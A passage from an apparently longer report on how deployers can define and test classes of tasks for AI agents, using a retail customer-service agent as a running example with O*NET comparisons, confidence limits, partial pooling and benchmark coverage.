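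O*NET ranks tasks by how central they are to the job. It calls a task core if it has a relevance of at least 67 percent and an average importance rating of at least 3, and supplemental otherwise. *Customer Service Representatives*, an undated copy of O*NET's data on another website, lists the refund statement as supplemental and the change-of-address statement as core. A deployer who took "core" to mean "safe to automate" would be mistaking this ranking for a measure of harm.

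Much AI use is unrelated to any occupation. Anthropic classified 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February as personal, yet these still received occupational labels. A rise in questions about sport, product comparisons and home maintenance lowered the average wage Anthropic assigned to Claude's tasks. Agents may also develop kinds of work that no human job includes. Anthropic expects AI systems to interact with each other more often, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers cannot track.

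O*NET is still worth using as a reference. It is public, covers a wide range of work and gives every task statement an identifier, so a company and its auditor can refer to the same entry. The company can also compare its figures with outside ones such as Anthropic's. It can do all this without using O*NET's wording to define what its agents are permitted to do.

### Benchmarks, industries and the firm itself

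Deployers can also take classes from benchmark domains, the fields that benchmarks' test problems cover, such as software engineering or airline support. Test results already exist for these classes. But benchmark builders need tasks they can simulate and score, so they have reason to favour work with quick, checkable answers. That leaves gaps for work whose mistakes take months to appear. A domain's name can also be broader than the tasks it contains. "Retail" might cover returns and exchanges in one benchmark and product recommendations in another.

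An industry's own list of use cases is written in familiar language, so a bank, its supervisor and its insurer will all have some idea of what "fraud detection" means. However, a use case usually describes a business purpose. Fraud detection might involve reading transactions, freezing an account and writing to its owner, and a bank could reasonably want an agent to do only the first. The entries would have to be divided into activities before the list could serve as a task bound. The list will also lack new uses until someone in the industry has tried them.

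The firm's own process list, meaning the procedures it has already written for its staff, is usually the closest fit. A good entry states what starts the process, which system the work happens in and who may approve it. With these details, the firm can connect a class of task to particular tools and records, which it cannot do with O*NET. A process list also separates work that the firm already treats differently, such as refunds with and without a manager's approval.

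Its weaknesses come from the same source. Another shop may distinguish refunds from credits differently, so evidence from one shop may not apply to the other. An outside auditor has to learn the firm's vocabulary. Procedures written for staff often leave things to common sense, or omit requests that staff handle without thinking. For example, the shop's manual may not cover which lamps are safe in a nursery, although customers ask about this.

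Records of past requests can reveal such omissions. In addition to labeling requests with O*NET tasks, Anthropic groups similar requests without a fixed list. One group in the November API sample, "Classify and categorize emails into predefined labels", made up 0.23 percent of traffic. The shop could group last year's chats the same way and compare the groups with its manual. It would then need to add a class for any frequent requests that match no process in the manual, or explicitly exclude them.

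### Choosing a list for the retail agent

The shop can compare the candidate lists using a few hundred past chats. It tries to classify each request under every list, and counts the requests that fit no class and those that fit more than one. It then checks whether any class combines work that it would want to permit separately. The shop also needs dated versions of the list to tell later which definitions applied on a given day. Outsiders who have to judge the limit need definitions they can understand.

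These criteria can conflict. O*NET has public definitions and dated releases, but the shop's manual is better at separating refunds from exchanges. Separating permitted from forbidden work should take priority, because the shop cannot state its limit with a class that contains both, while it can always explain a private definition to an auditor.

The table sets the retail agent's three functions beside the closest O*NET task statements. The process entries in the last column are invented.

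| Function | Closest O*NET task statement | Other work in the same statement | Entry in the shop's process list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | Conferring with customers to give information | Taking orders, cancelling accounts | Report the contents, status and expected delivery date of the customer's own order |
| Address changes | Preparing change-of-address records | Completing contract forms, ending a service | Change the delivery address of an order that has not left the warehouse |
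| Refunds | Resolving service or billing complaints | Exchanging goods, adjusting bills | Return up to 100 euros to the card that paid for the order |

O*NET has a statement for each of the shop's functions, but every one would also permit something the shop never intended. The problem is worse at higher levels of O*NET, where "Respond to customer problems or inquiries" could cover both order questions and refunds, the two functions the shop most needs to keep apart. Grouping tasks by occupation puts all three functions in one class, along with the insurance claims.

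The shop therefore states its task bound in the words of its own process list and records the nearest O*NET statement, with its identifier and release, beside each entry. It should mark these references as approximate, especially the one for address changes. That statement covers preparing change-of-address records, while the retail agent redirects a single parcel. An auditor who treated the two as the same task might look for evidence of clerical accuracy and overlook the risk of the agent sending a parcel to a thief.

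## Choosing how finely to divide tasks

The shop's process list has one entry for refunds, which covers lamps that arrived broken, lamps in the wrong colour and parcels that never arrived. The shop could treat all refunds as one task class, or divide them by reason, product and price into dozens of classes. How finely a list divides work is called its granularity.

Broad classes can hide differences in difficulty and harm. *The O*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* reduces O*NET to 18 activities, and one of them, "analysis", covers 1,732 task statements from settings as different as research and finance. An agent that scores well on average across analysis tasks could still be bad at company accounts.

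Dividing tasks into narrow classes creates more classes, so a fixed number of tests leaves little evidence about each one. The software also has more classes to tell apart from similar ones. Three classes make 3 pairs, 12 make 66 and 52 make 1,326, although most of those pairs would be hard to confuse.

### How O*NET's tasks compare with agents' tools

O*NET's task statements offer a ready-made level of detail, and a large collection of agents' tools shows how well it fits. Developers often connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server gives an agent tools for working with something like a calendar or a payment system. In May 2026, Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers in seven public directories. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) describes this collection,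 the Agentic Task Ecosystem.

For each tool, the researchers found the closest O*NET task statement and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task. A tool failed if it only informed the person doing the work, or if it handled one step of a process that a person still coordinated. Only about 18,000 tools, or 2.6 percent, passed.

Those tools match 1,380 task statements, about 15 percent of those describing work that software could perform. More than a thousand of the tools match a single graphic design statement, "Use computer software to generate new images". Of 923 occupations, 419 have no matching tools.

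Cohere calls the 2.6 percent a floor because companies also build private tools that no directory lists. The number of matching tools is certainly a floor, but the percentage is one only if private tools match O*NET more often than public tools do. Cohere thinks this is plausible because private tools probably handle more of the back-office work that O*NET describes.

Cohere then grouped the unmatched tools by similarity and got 1,136 categories that describe some kind of work.

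| Compared with O*NET's tasks | Categories | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer than one task | 693 | 61% | One component of "maintain configuration control" |
| Spans several tasks | 411 | 36% | Collecting, organising and analysing meeting transcripts |
| No counterpart | 35 | 3% | Assessing whether an agent can be trusted |

These counts add up to 1,139, three more than the stated total. Cohere doesn't explain the difference. Three categories may have received two labels, or one of the figures may be wrong, but the shares barely change either way. As a check, the researchers labelled 120 categories by hand without seeing the model's answers. They reached the same overall conclusion, though they found slightly fewer categories of new work.

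O*NET's tasks are too large for some tools and too small for others, so dividing every task statement further would not fix the mismatch. A deployer who permitted "maintain configuration control" would admit dozens of different tools, while one who permitted only collecting transcripts would block a tool that also analyses them. Many other tools only keep agents running, for example by registering them or managing their sessions, and an occupational list has no entry for that work.

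The table shows that a deployer cannot take the size of its task classes from O*NET and has to choose it on other grounds, beginning with how much evidence it can collect. The figures don't measure how much work agents can do, since an agent can combine several tools to complete a task. They also count categories, which may contain very different numbers of tools.

### What 600 tests can show

Suppose an agent fails at a rate *p*, and each test is an independent, random example of the work it will do. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

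*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The table applies the formula to 600 tests without a single failure, divided evenly among the classes.

| Classes | Tests per class | Upper limit for each class | Total tests needed for 0.5% in every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 12 | 50 | 5.8% | 7,200 |
| 52 | About 11 | About 24% | 31,200 |

One failure raises the upper limit much more for a class with few tests. If the agent fails 1 test out of 50, the limit rises from 5.8 to 9.1 percent. If it fails 1 out of 600, the limit rises only from 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

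The evidence is the same 600 tests either way, even though the single broad class looks safer. If one-twelfth of the work failed 5.8 percent of the time and the rest never failed, the overall failure rate would be just under 0.5 percent. A limit of 0.5 percent for the whole class can therefore hold even if one kind of task fails more than once in 20 attempts.

Adding classes also raises the chance that at least one limit is too low. Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so with 12 classes that chance can reach 46 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all 12 limits together, the deployer would have to quote a limit of about 10 percent for each class.

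The formula assumes that tests are chosen at random, so old chats that customers complained about would not qualify. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) sampled chatbot responses that users had already rated, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear as the others. The estimates of satisfaction were biased, and larger samples did not remove the bias.

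A deployer can still test some classes more heavily than others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) allows evaluators to oversample categories with little previous testing, as long as they know how the test mix differs from the mix in real use and can correct for it.

### Borrowing evidence from related classes

A deployer that cannot run thousands of tests can use results from related classes to improve its estimate for each class. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes partial pooling, a compromise between estimating every group separately and treating them all as the same. Partial pooling gives steadier estimates than either extreme, particularly when some groups have much less data than others.

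In the standard model that Kawano and colleagues build on, the estimate for a class is a weighted average:

estimate = γ × (the class's own rate) + (1 − γ) × (the rate that related classes suggest)

The weight γ equals σ²/(σ² + *d*), where *d* is the sampling variance of the class's own rate and σ² measures how much classes' true rates differ from the model's predictions. Because *d* shrinks as tests accumulate, a class with few tests has a large *d* and a small γ, so its estimate comes mostly from related classes.

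In an invented example, the retail agent fails 2 of 10 tests on missing parcels, or 20 percent, while the model predicts 2 percent from other refunds. Suppose that true rates typically lie 3 percentage points from the model's predictions. With 10 tests, the sampling error is about 13 points, γ is about 0.05, and the pooled estimate is 3 percent. If the agent failed 80 of 400 tests instead, γ would be about 0.7 and the estimate 14.5 percent. The observed failure rate is 20 percent in both cases, but with only 10 tests, pooling treats nearly all of the excess over 2 percent as chance. This is sensible if missing parcels resemble other refunds, but otherwise it can dangerously understate the failure rate.

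Kawano and colleagues measured the benefits of pooling on two datasets for which they knew every outcome. The first was a set of 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, answered by Microsoft's phi-4 model. They sampled a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. Estimates based only on each type's own answers had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pooling alone barely improved on that. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used the grouping of task types into benchmarks and records of how difficult each question had been for earlier models.

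The second dataset contained 68,371 user ratings of chatbot responses in 63 groups. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the best method cut the average width of the 95 percent intervals from 15 points to 7, on a scale of 1 to 100. It relied on a language model's guess at each rating and on details of the conversations. In both datasets, most of the gain came from additional information about the tasks.

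Someone still has to decide which classes are related. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shares evidence within a domain but not between domains. For example, results in Python affect the estimate for C++ but not the one for law.

Their own data show how this can mislead. They put two reading comprehension tests in the same domain, and for three of their four models, the two scores differed by 7 points or less. The fourth, GPT-4o, scored 91 percent on one test and 55 percent on the other. A tester who pooled many results from the easier test with a few from the harder one would have badly overestimated GPT-4o.

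Pooling also cannot replace missing evidence. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a model of this kind produces estimates even for comparisons with very little data, but it cannot supply evidence to connect parts of the data that have nothing in common. For a task class with no tests, the estimate would rest entirely on the assumption that the class behaves like the others.

### When the mix of tasks changes

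The failure rate of a broad class depends on both the agent and the mix of tasks customers bring. In the invented table below, the agent handles each kind of refund as well in December as in spring, but far more parcels go missing in December.

| Reason for refund | Failure rate | Share in spring | Share in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item arrived broken | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong item arrived | 1% | 25% | 20% |
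| Parcel never arrived | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| **All refunds** | | **1.45% fail** | **4.6% fail** |

The overall rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its failure rate. It more than triples, although the agent has not changed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call such a set of shares an operational profile, a term from software engineering. They define reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. By that measure, the agent's chance of handling 50 refunds in a row correctly falls from 48 percent in spring to 9 percent in December. The calculation assumes each task starts afresh, which they warn may not hold for agents with memory.

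Repeating the spring tests would not reveal the problem. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. They would only give the shop a more precise estimate of the spring rate.

The mix of tasks can even decide which system looks best. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compared methods for finding the right skill for an agent to use. One method led when a certain kind of query had no weight in the score, and another led once that kind had at least half the weight, though no method's predictions had changed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting a benchmark's score in each domain by how often users bring that kind of work. A deployer can estimate this frequency from its logs.

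Weighting by last year's logs helps only if this year's customers want similar things. A safer approach is to use the failure rate for the worst kind of task in the class, because the overall rate can't exceed it. If the shop can accept a 10 percent failure rate on refunds, it can ignore the mix of requests. Otherwise, it should make missing parcels a separate class.

### When to split a class and when to merge

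By the same reasoning, a deployer should split a class when some of its tasks differ from the rest in how often the agent fails, how severe the failures are or which controls the tasks need, and the difference is large enough to change what the deployer would do. It should merge classes that are alike in all three respects.

Severity and controls are the best place to start, because a deployer can often judge them before running any tests. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 MCP tools by whether they perceive, reason or act, and by how much is at stake in the occupation they serve. Most of the tools that act serve medium-stakes occupations, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, but finance is an exception. The number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, and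 many of them handle cryptocurrency transactions that may be irreversible. The ratings of stakes cover whole occupations and don't separate an accountant's payments from the same accountant's lookups, so a deployer should make that division itself.

Splits based on failure rates need more caution. Suppose an agent fails 1 of 50 tests in one class and 4 of 50 in another. Given five total failures, a gap at least that wide would appear about 36 percent of the time even if both classes had the same true failure rate. Anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 600 tests will also find a group that looks bad by chance. The deployer should give a reason for the split, then check the split on new tests.

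Merging classes is easy to misuse. Combining 12 classes that had no failures in testing lowers the quoted limit from 5.8 to 0.5 percent without any new tests. When a class has too little evidence and its failures would be serious, the honest options are to run more tests, supervise the agent more closely or exclude the class.

Deployers may also have to merge two classes that their software cannot distinguish. The merged class should then get the stricter of the two classes' controls, and the deployer should plan for the higher failure rate.

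### Limiting difficulty instead of subject

All these classes group tasks by what they involve. A deployer could instead permit any task that is easy enough for the agent, regardless of subject, but would need a way to rate a task's difficulty before the agent attempts it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers tested 15 models on those questions. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on that scale, even if it is strong on the others.

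The researchers then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer each question correctly. They scored it by how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now well out of date. Few of the questions resembled an agent's work.

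Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did something similar for coding agents. Their formula is

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

Here θ_model is the language model's ability, θ_scaffold is what the software around it adds, and β_task is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the result into a probability. To estimate the difficulty of new tasks, a language model rated them on features such as how much specialist knowledge they need.

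On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, these predictions scored 0.84 on the same measure, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. On two unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictions scored 0.70 and 0.74, while a similar baseline scored 0.57 and 0.64.

Some of this accuracy came from information a deployer would not have when a request arrives. The ratings drew on a correct solution to each problem and the tests for checking it. When the ratings used only the problem statement, the score on SWE-bench Verified was 0.79.

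In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole classes of work. They asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for 18 activities, such as coding, checking and building rapport, then compared the answers with the abilities of six AI systems. Nearly every activity relied on the same core of planning, memory and language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18, so the abilities required did little to distinguish one activity from another.

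That result may partly reflect the method. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required, so the scores can be used to compare systems but not to estimate their chance of success. The researchers also tested the models without the tools and memory that an agent would have. A finer version of the method, based on interviews, rates separate duties within a job, such as informing customers about their rights.

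Limiting agents by difficulty has two advantages. A deployer can rate the difficulty of a request that fits no existing class. A task's demands also stay the same when the model improves, so the deployer can raise the permitted level after an upgrade without rewriting the list.

However, a task's difficulty helps predict whether an agent will succeed, not how much harm a mistake would do. A large refund takes no more reasoning than a small one, but getting it wrong can lose more money. The levels are also easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues define an ability of 4 as a 50 percent chance of success at level 4, which is far too low for handling refunds. Raters may also disagree about the levels. Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate their test questions, and dropped 2 of their 18 abilities because the ratings hardly agreed.

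Difficulty works better as a second condition within a task class, as "rural" or "urban" qualifies "interstate". The class limits what the agent's mistakes can affect, and the cases rated hardest within it go to a person.

### Dividing the retail agent's tasks

The shop now applies the rule to the retail agent's three classes. All the figures here are invented.

Customer questions about the contents, status or delivery date of an order stay in one task class, because the agent reads the same record to answer them and a wrong answer rarely does much harm.

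Address changes are split into two classes because they need different controls. The agent can send a parcel to an address already saved in the account by itself. For a new address, the shop wants the account holder to confirm by email first, to guard against theft.

Refunds also become two classes. Broken and wrong items stay together because the agent fails on 1 percent of each, the sums are similar and a photograph can support either claim. Missing parcels form the other class because the agent fails on 10 percent of them and the evidence has to come from the courier. The shop decides against another split at 50 euros because it would treat refunds above and below that amount the same way.

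The shop can run 600 tests. It uses none on refunds for missing parcels, because its staff will approve those refunds until the agent improves.

| Task class | Tests | Upper limit if no test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 100 | 3.0% |
| Change to a saved address | 100 | 3.0% |
| Change to a new address | 150 | 2.0% |
| Refund for a broken or wrong item | 250 | 1.2% |
| Refund for a missing parcel | 0 | None; staff approve each refund |

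Order questions are by far the most common request, but refunds get the most tests because their failures cost money. The shop should expect some failures in these tests, since a true failure rate of 1 percent would produce two or three in 250 tests on average. Two failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 2.5 percent, and the shop has to decide before testing whether it could accept that figure. Because refund claims involving items from more than one order are harder, the shop also has the agent pass them to the staff.

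## Testing an agent class by class with benchmarks

The shop has 600 tests to run, but model developers already publish benchmark scores, often by domain, and one of the domains may well be "retail". A retail score of 90 percent means that one model, with one set of software around it, passed 90 percent of a fixed set of tasks under one scoring rule. To apply that score to its own refunds, the shop has to know how closely the benchmark's tasks and working conditions resemble its own, and whether a pass on the benchmark would count as a correct refund at the shop.

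### Which kinds of work benchmarks cover

Many classes of work have hardly any benchmark scores to start from. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks and sorted them using O*NET. Because three of the benchmarks supply two-thirds of the tasks and many tasks are near-repeats, the researchers drew tasks from the large benchmarks in small batches until new batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 tasks.

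GPT-5 was given the instructions for each task and the whole classification, and was asked for every category that applied. The classification consists of 23 job families, such as management and law, and 41 work activities, such as getting information.

The benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment. Other fields also do most of their work on computers but have few benchmark tasks.

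| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

These shares are out of 19,179 examples, more than the number of tasks sampled, probably because a task counts once for each job family it belongs to. If so, the sample contains about 270 management examples and about 60 legal ones. Sixty examples scattered across benchmarks with different tools and scoring rules are weak evidence of how well an agent does legal work. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven coverage to benchmark builders' preference for work that is easy to specify and check.

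The tests also cover activities unevenly, mostly involving getting information and working with computers. They rarely involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do. The choice of benchmarks may slightly exaggerate this gap, since the 43 do not include τ-bench, a well-known family of customer service tests.

People checked samples of GPT-5's labels. They agreed with 90.9 percent of the job family labels and 89.3 percent of the activity labels, according to the paper's main text. An appendix gives 92 and 93 percent and describes a different sample. Both sets of figures mean that people disagreed with roughly one label in ten, mostly because the task was vague. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could be media work or computing. Errors at that rate cannot overturn the finding about computing, but a few dozen mislabelled tasks would be enough to double law's 0.3 percent.

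The overlap between classes matters more to a deployer because scores for "finance" and "office work" may rest partly on the same tasks. In the sample, 77.1 percent of examples belong to more than one job family, and 8.5 percent belong to more than three. If an agent fails a task that involves reading a courier's invoice, correcting a spreadsheet and writing to the supplier, both scores fall, and the deployer cannot tell from them which step went wrong. To get a score for one class, a deployer has to pick out tasks that belong only to that class, or score the steps separately.

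### The most complex task an agent can handle

A single score also averages over easy and hard tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting the most complex task that an agent can complete reliably, with complexity defined as the number of steps.

The researchers start from logs of agents working on the benchmarks. Software groups small actions, such as clicks, into meaningful steps, and groups those steps into larger pieces of work. A piece's complexity is the number of smallest steps inside it. For example, opening one section of a dictionary website has a complexity of 1, while filling in a PDF form with calculated tax credits and then checking it has a complexity of 12. The researchers count steps rather than human working time, which also depends on the person's ability, or raw clicks, which depend on the agent's tools.

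For each complexity level *k*, SR(*k*) is the share of tasks that the agent completes. The deployer chooses a threshold *H*, such as 80 percent, and then

autonomy = the largest *k* for which SR(*k*) ≥ *H*

Autonomy here means what an agent can finish alone. Feng and colleagues used the word for how much a developer lets an agent do alone, which is a separate decision.

The table gives invented results for one agent.

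| Complexity | Tasks tried | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 92% |
| 4 | 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The agent's autonomy is 3 with a threshold of 90 percent and 5 with a threshold of 80 percent. The lower threshold gives 5 even though the agent falls short at level 4, because the formula ignores gaps below the highest passing level. The level 5 result is based on only 11 tasks, and the 95 percent lower confidence limit on its success rate is 53 percent.

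Wang and colleagues say that the result should have statistical confidence behind it, but their formula does not include this requirement. A cautious deployer would add it by comparing the lower confidence limits with the threshold and stopping at the first level that fails. This agent would then reach level 3 at the 80 percent threshold but only level 1 at 90 percent.

The step count is a rough guide to complexity. The researchers had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task more complex in 82.6 percent of pairs. The count does not measure how much the steps depend on each other or whether conditions change during the work.

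In the logs, agents' success rate in software engineering fell sharply as measured complexity rose, even though agents do well in that field overall. Few logs outside computing, business and office work contained tasks with a complexity above 6, so there is little data on harder tasks in most fields. Agents did best at reasoning and producing output. Even in simple tasks, they were weaker at finding information and dealing with people, which make up most of the retail agent's job. The logs come from older models, so today's success rates should be higher, and agents may now be weak in different areas.

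If a task is too complex for the chosen threshold, Wang and colleagues advise dividing it. An agent that can't reliably implement a whole learning algorithm may manage one loop of it. Dividing the task helps if a person checks each part. If nobody does, and the agent has an independent 95 percent chance of completing each of five parts, it has only a 77 percent chance of completing all five.

### How three kinds of benchmark divide their tasks

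**By industry.** τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, tests agents on customer service in three industries. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training agents, the retail tasks cover returns, exchanges and refunds, the airline tasks cover changes to bookings, seats and fares, and the telecom tasks cover accounts, service plans and troubleshooting. The agent gets tools and a written policy for each industry, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent passes if the database ends in exactly the correct state.

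This is the closest public test to the retail agent's work, but "retail" mixes refunds with exchanges, which the shop does not allow. Checking the database also can't catch a wrong answer to an order question, because answering a question doesn't change any records.

*MAD-OPD* reports one score averaged over the three domains, while *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), another training paper, reports a score for each domain. Separate scores are much more useful for testing an agent class by class. For example, a hypothetical average of 80 percent could come from 80 in every domain, or from 95 in telecom, 90 in airline and 55 in retail.

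GDPval and TheAgentCompany test agents on realistic office tasks from many occupations. GDPval sorts its tasks by industry sector, using labels from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Wang and colleagues found that its 220 tasks covered 47.8 percent of the job families in their scheme, which would be 11 of 23. No other benchmark in their collection covered more. TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks covered 30.4 percent, or 7 families, but nearly as many work activities as GDPval. TheAgentCompany also scores agents at checkpoints during a task, which helps show where an agent failed.

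If 220 tasks were spread evenly over 11 families, each family would have 20, which is too few to support a claim about any one family. Broad benchmarks like these suit a company comparing models for professional work in general.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs an agent on each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run.

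The suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a horizon of several hours on the suite doesn't apply to customer service. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields. Horizons grew exponentially in those fields too, but from different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

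### The latest results by kind of work

Agents' performance can also vary widely within a class as narrow as coding for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' performance on the company's internal work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
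|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The same article reports success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The 54-point gap is more than twice the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks over seven months. Differences in task length may explain some of the gap, and the researchers presumably gave the agents work they expected them to manage. Even so, a permission for "coding agents in AI research" would cover both work that agents usually finish and work that they usually don't.

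Agents' performance can also differ between tasks with checkable results and tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some measures. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that success on checkable work does not always carry over to other tasks, but two kinds of task are too few to show how far it carries over in general.

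### One ability or many

One of two ways to read results like these is that a single general ability explains most scores, and a model that is better at code will usually be better at everything else. Two findings support this reading. Growth was exponential across METR's domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first throughout Prunty and colleagues' comparison. If this reading is right, a deployer can learn a good deal about an untested class from the tested ones.

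On the other reading, an agent's strengths and weaknesses differ by domain, so its score in one domain is a poor guide to its score in another. METR's wide range of horizons supports this reading, as do the gaps within OpenAI's results.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the chance of success is σ(θ − β), where each model has one ability θ and each domain has one difficulty β. This is a simpler version of Ge and colleagues' formula. The figures below are invented.

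| Model | Ability | Success in retail (difficulty 0) | Success in law (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 50% |

A single number per model accounts for the whole difference between A and B, and B ranks first in both retail and law. B's retail score still doesn't justify giving it legal work. The evidence roughly suggests that models can keep the same ranking across domains even when their scores differ greatly from one domain to another.

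Benchmarks give only a rough measure of how well an agent handles a class of tasks. GPT-4o alone did much worse on one of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' two reading tests than on the other, which a single ability can't explain. Fair comparisons are also scarce, because different benchmarks usually test different combinations of model and software. Wang and colleagues could make controlled comparisons only on a few coding benchmarks. On those, Claude models did better than GPT models and the OpenHands framework did better than SWE-agent, but mainly on tasks of medium complexity, and they warn that the order may change at other levels.

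Benchmark scores, read as measures of general ability, can help a buyer choose between two models. But a deployer deciding which classes of task to allow an agent needs to know how often it fails at each one, such as refunds, and can't infer that from the agent being the best model available.

### Why a test score may not hold in deployment

Even a benchmark score for the right class is measured with someone else's tools, policy and customers. The shop might allow returns for 30 days where the benchmark's policy allows 14, or have two payment tools where the benchmark has one. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, so replacing the policy document alone could change the results.

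Test conversations can also be simpler than their domain's name suggests. *T1-Bench* (2026) includes a flight search in which the simulated customer asks for flights from Harrisburg to Portland with a particular airline but is instructed not to book. The agent makes one correct search and shows four flights. The customer picks one, then backs out when the agent asks for passenger and card details. The agent gets full marks on every measure, which is fair for a search but gives no evidence about whether it could have taken the payment correctly.

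The same benchmark can differ from paper to paper. On τ²-bench, *Rollout-Time Intervention* ends a conversation after 30 turns, while *MAD-OPD* allows 300 steps and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the customer. *MAD-OPD* also uses a release that corrects more than 75 airline and retail tasks, so older scores in those domains are partly based on faulty tasks.

Real work tends to be messier than benchmark tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

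Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of the gap. At 80 percent success, the task lengths that benchmark trends imply are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those at Google. The benchmark figures are estimates converted from a general capability index into METR's time horizons, so conversion errors could account for part of the ratio. But METR's own findings point in the same direction, and a ratio of 33 is large enough that a gap would remain even if the conversion were far off.

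The mix of tasks can differ as well. A retail benchmark with few missing parcels would tell the shop little about December.

#### One success and repeated success

Benchmarks use two measures of an agent's success over repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share on which it succeeds every time. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try four fixes and keep the one that works. Pass^*k* is the right measure for a customer service agent, which has to get the same kind of request right every day and can't issue several refunds to find the correct one.

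Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed on each task. METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares this agent with one that has a 50% chance of success on every task, assuming that the GPT-5 agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks and that attempts are independent.

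| Pattern | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 65% | 35% |

Both agents score 50 percent on a single attempt, but the second is more useful to a deployer because repeated runs show which tasks it always fails. If those tasks have something recognisable in common, the deployer can exclude them from the task bound. A task bound would not help with the first agent, because it is equally unreliable at every task.

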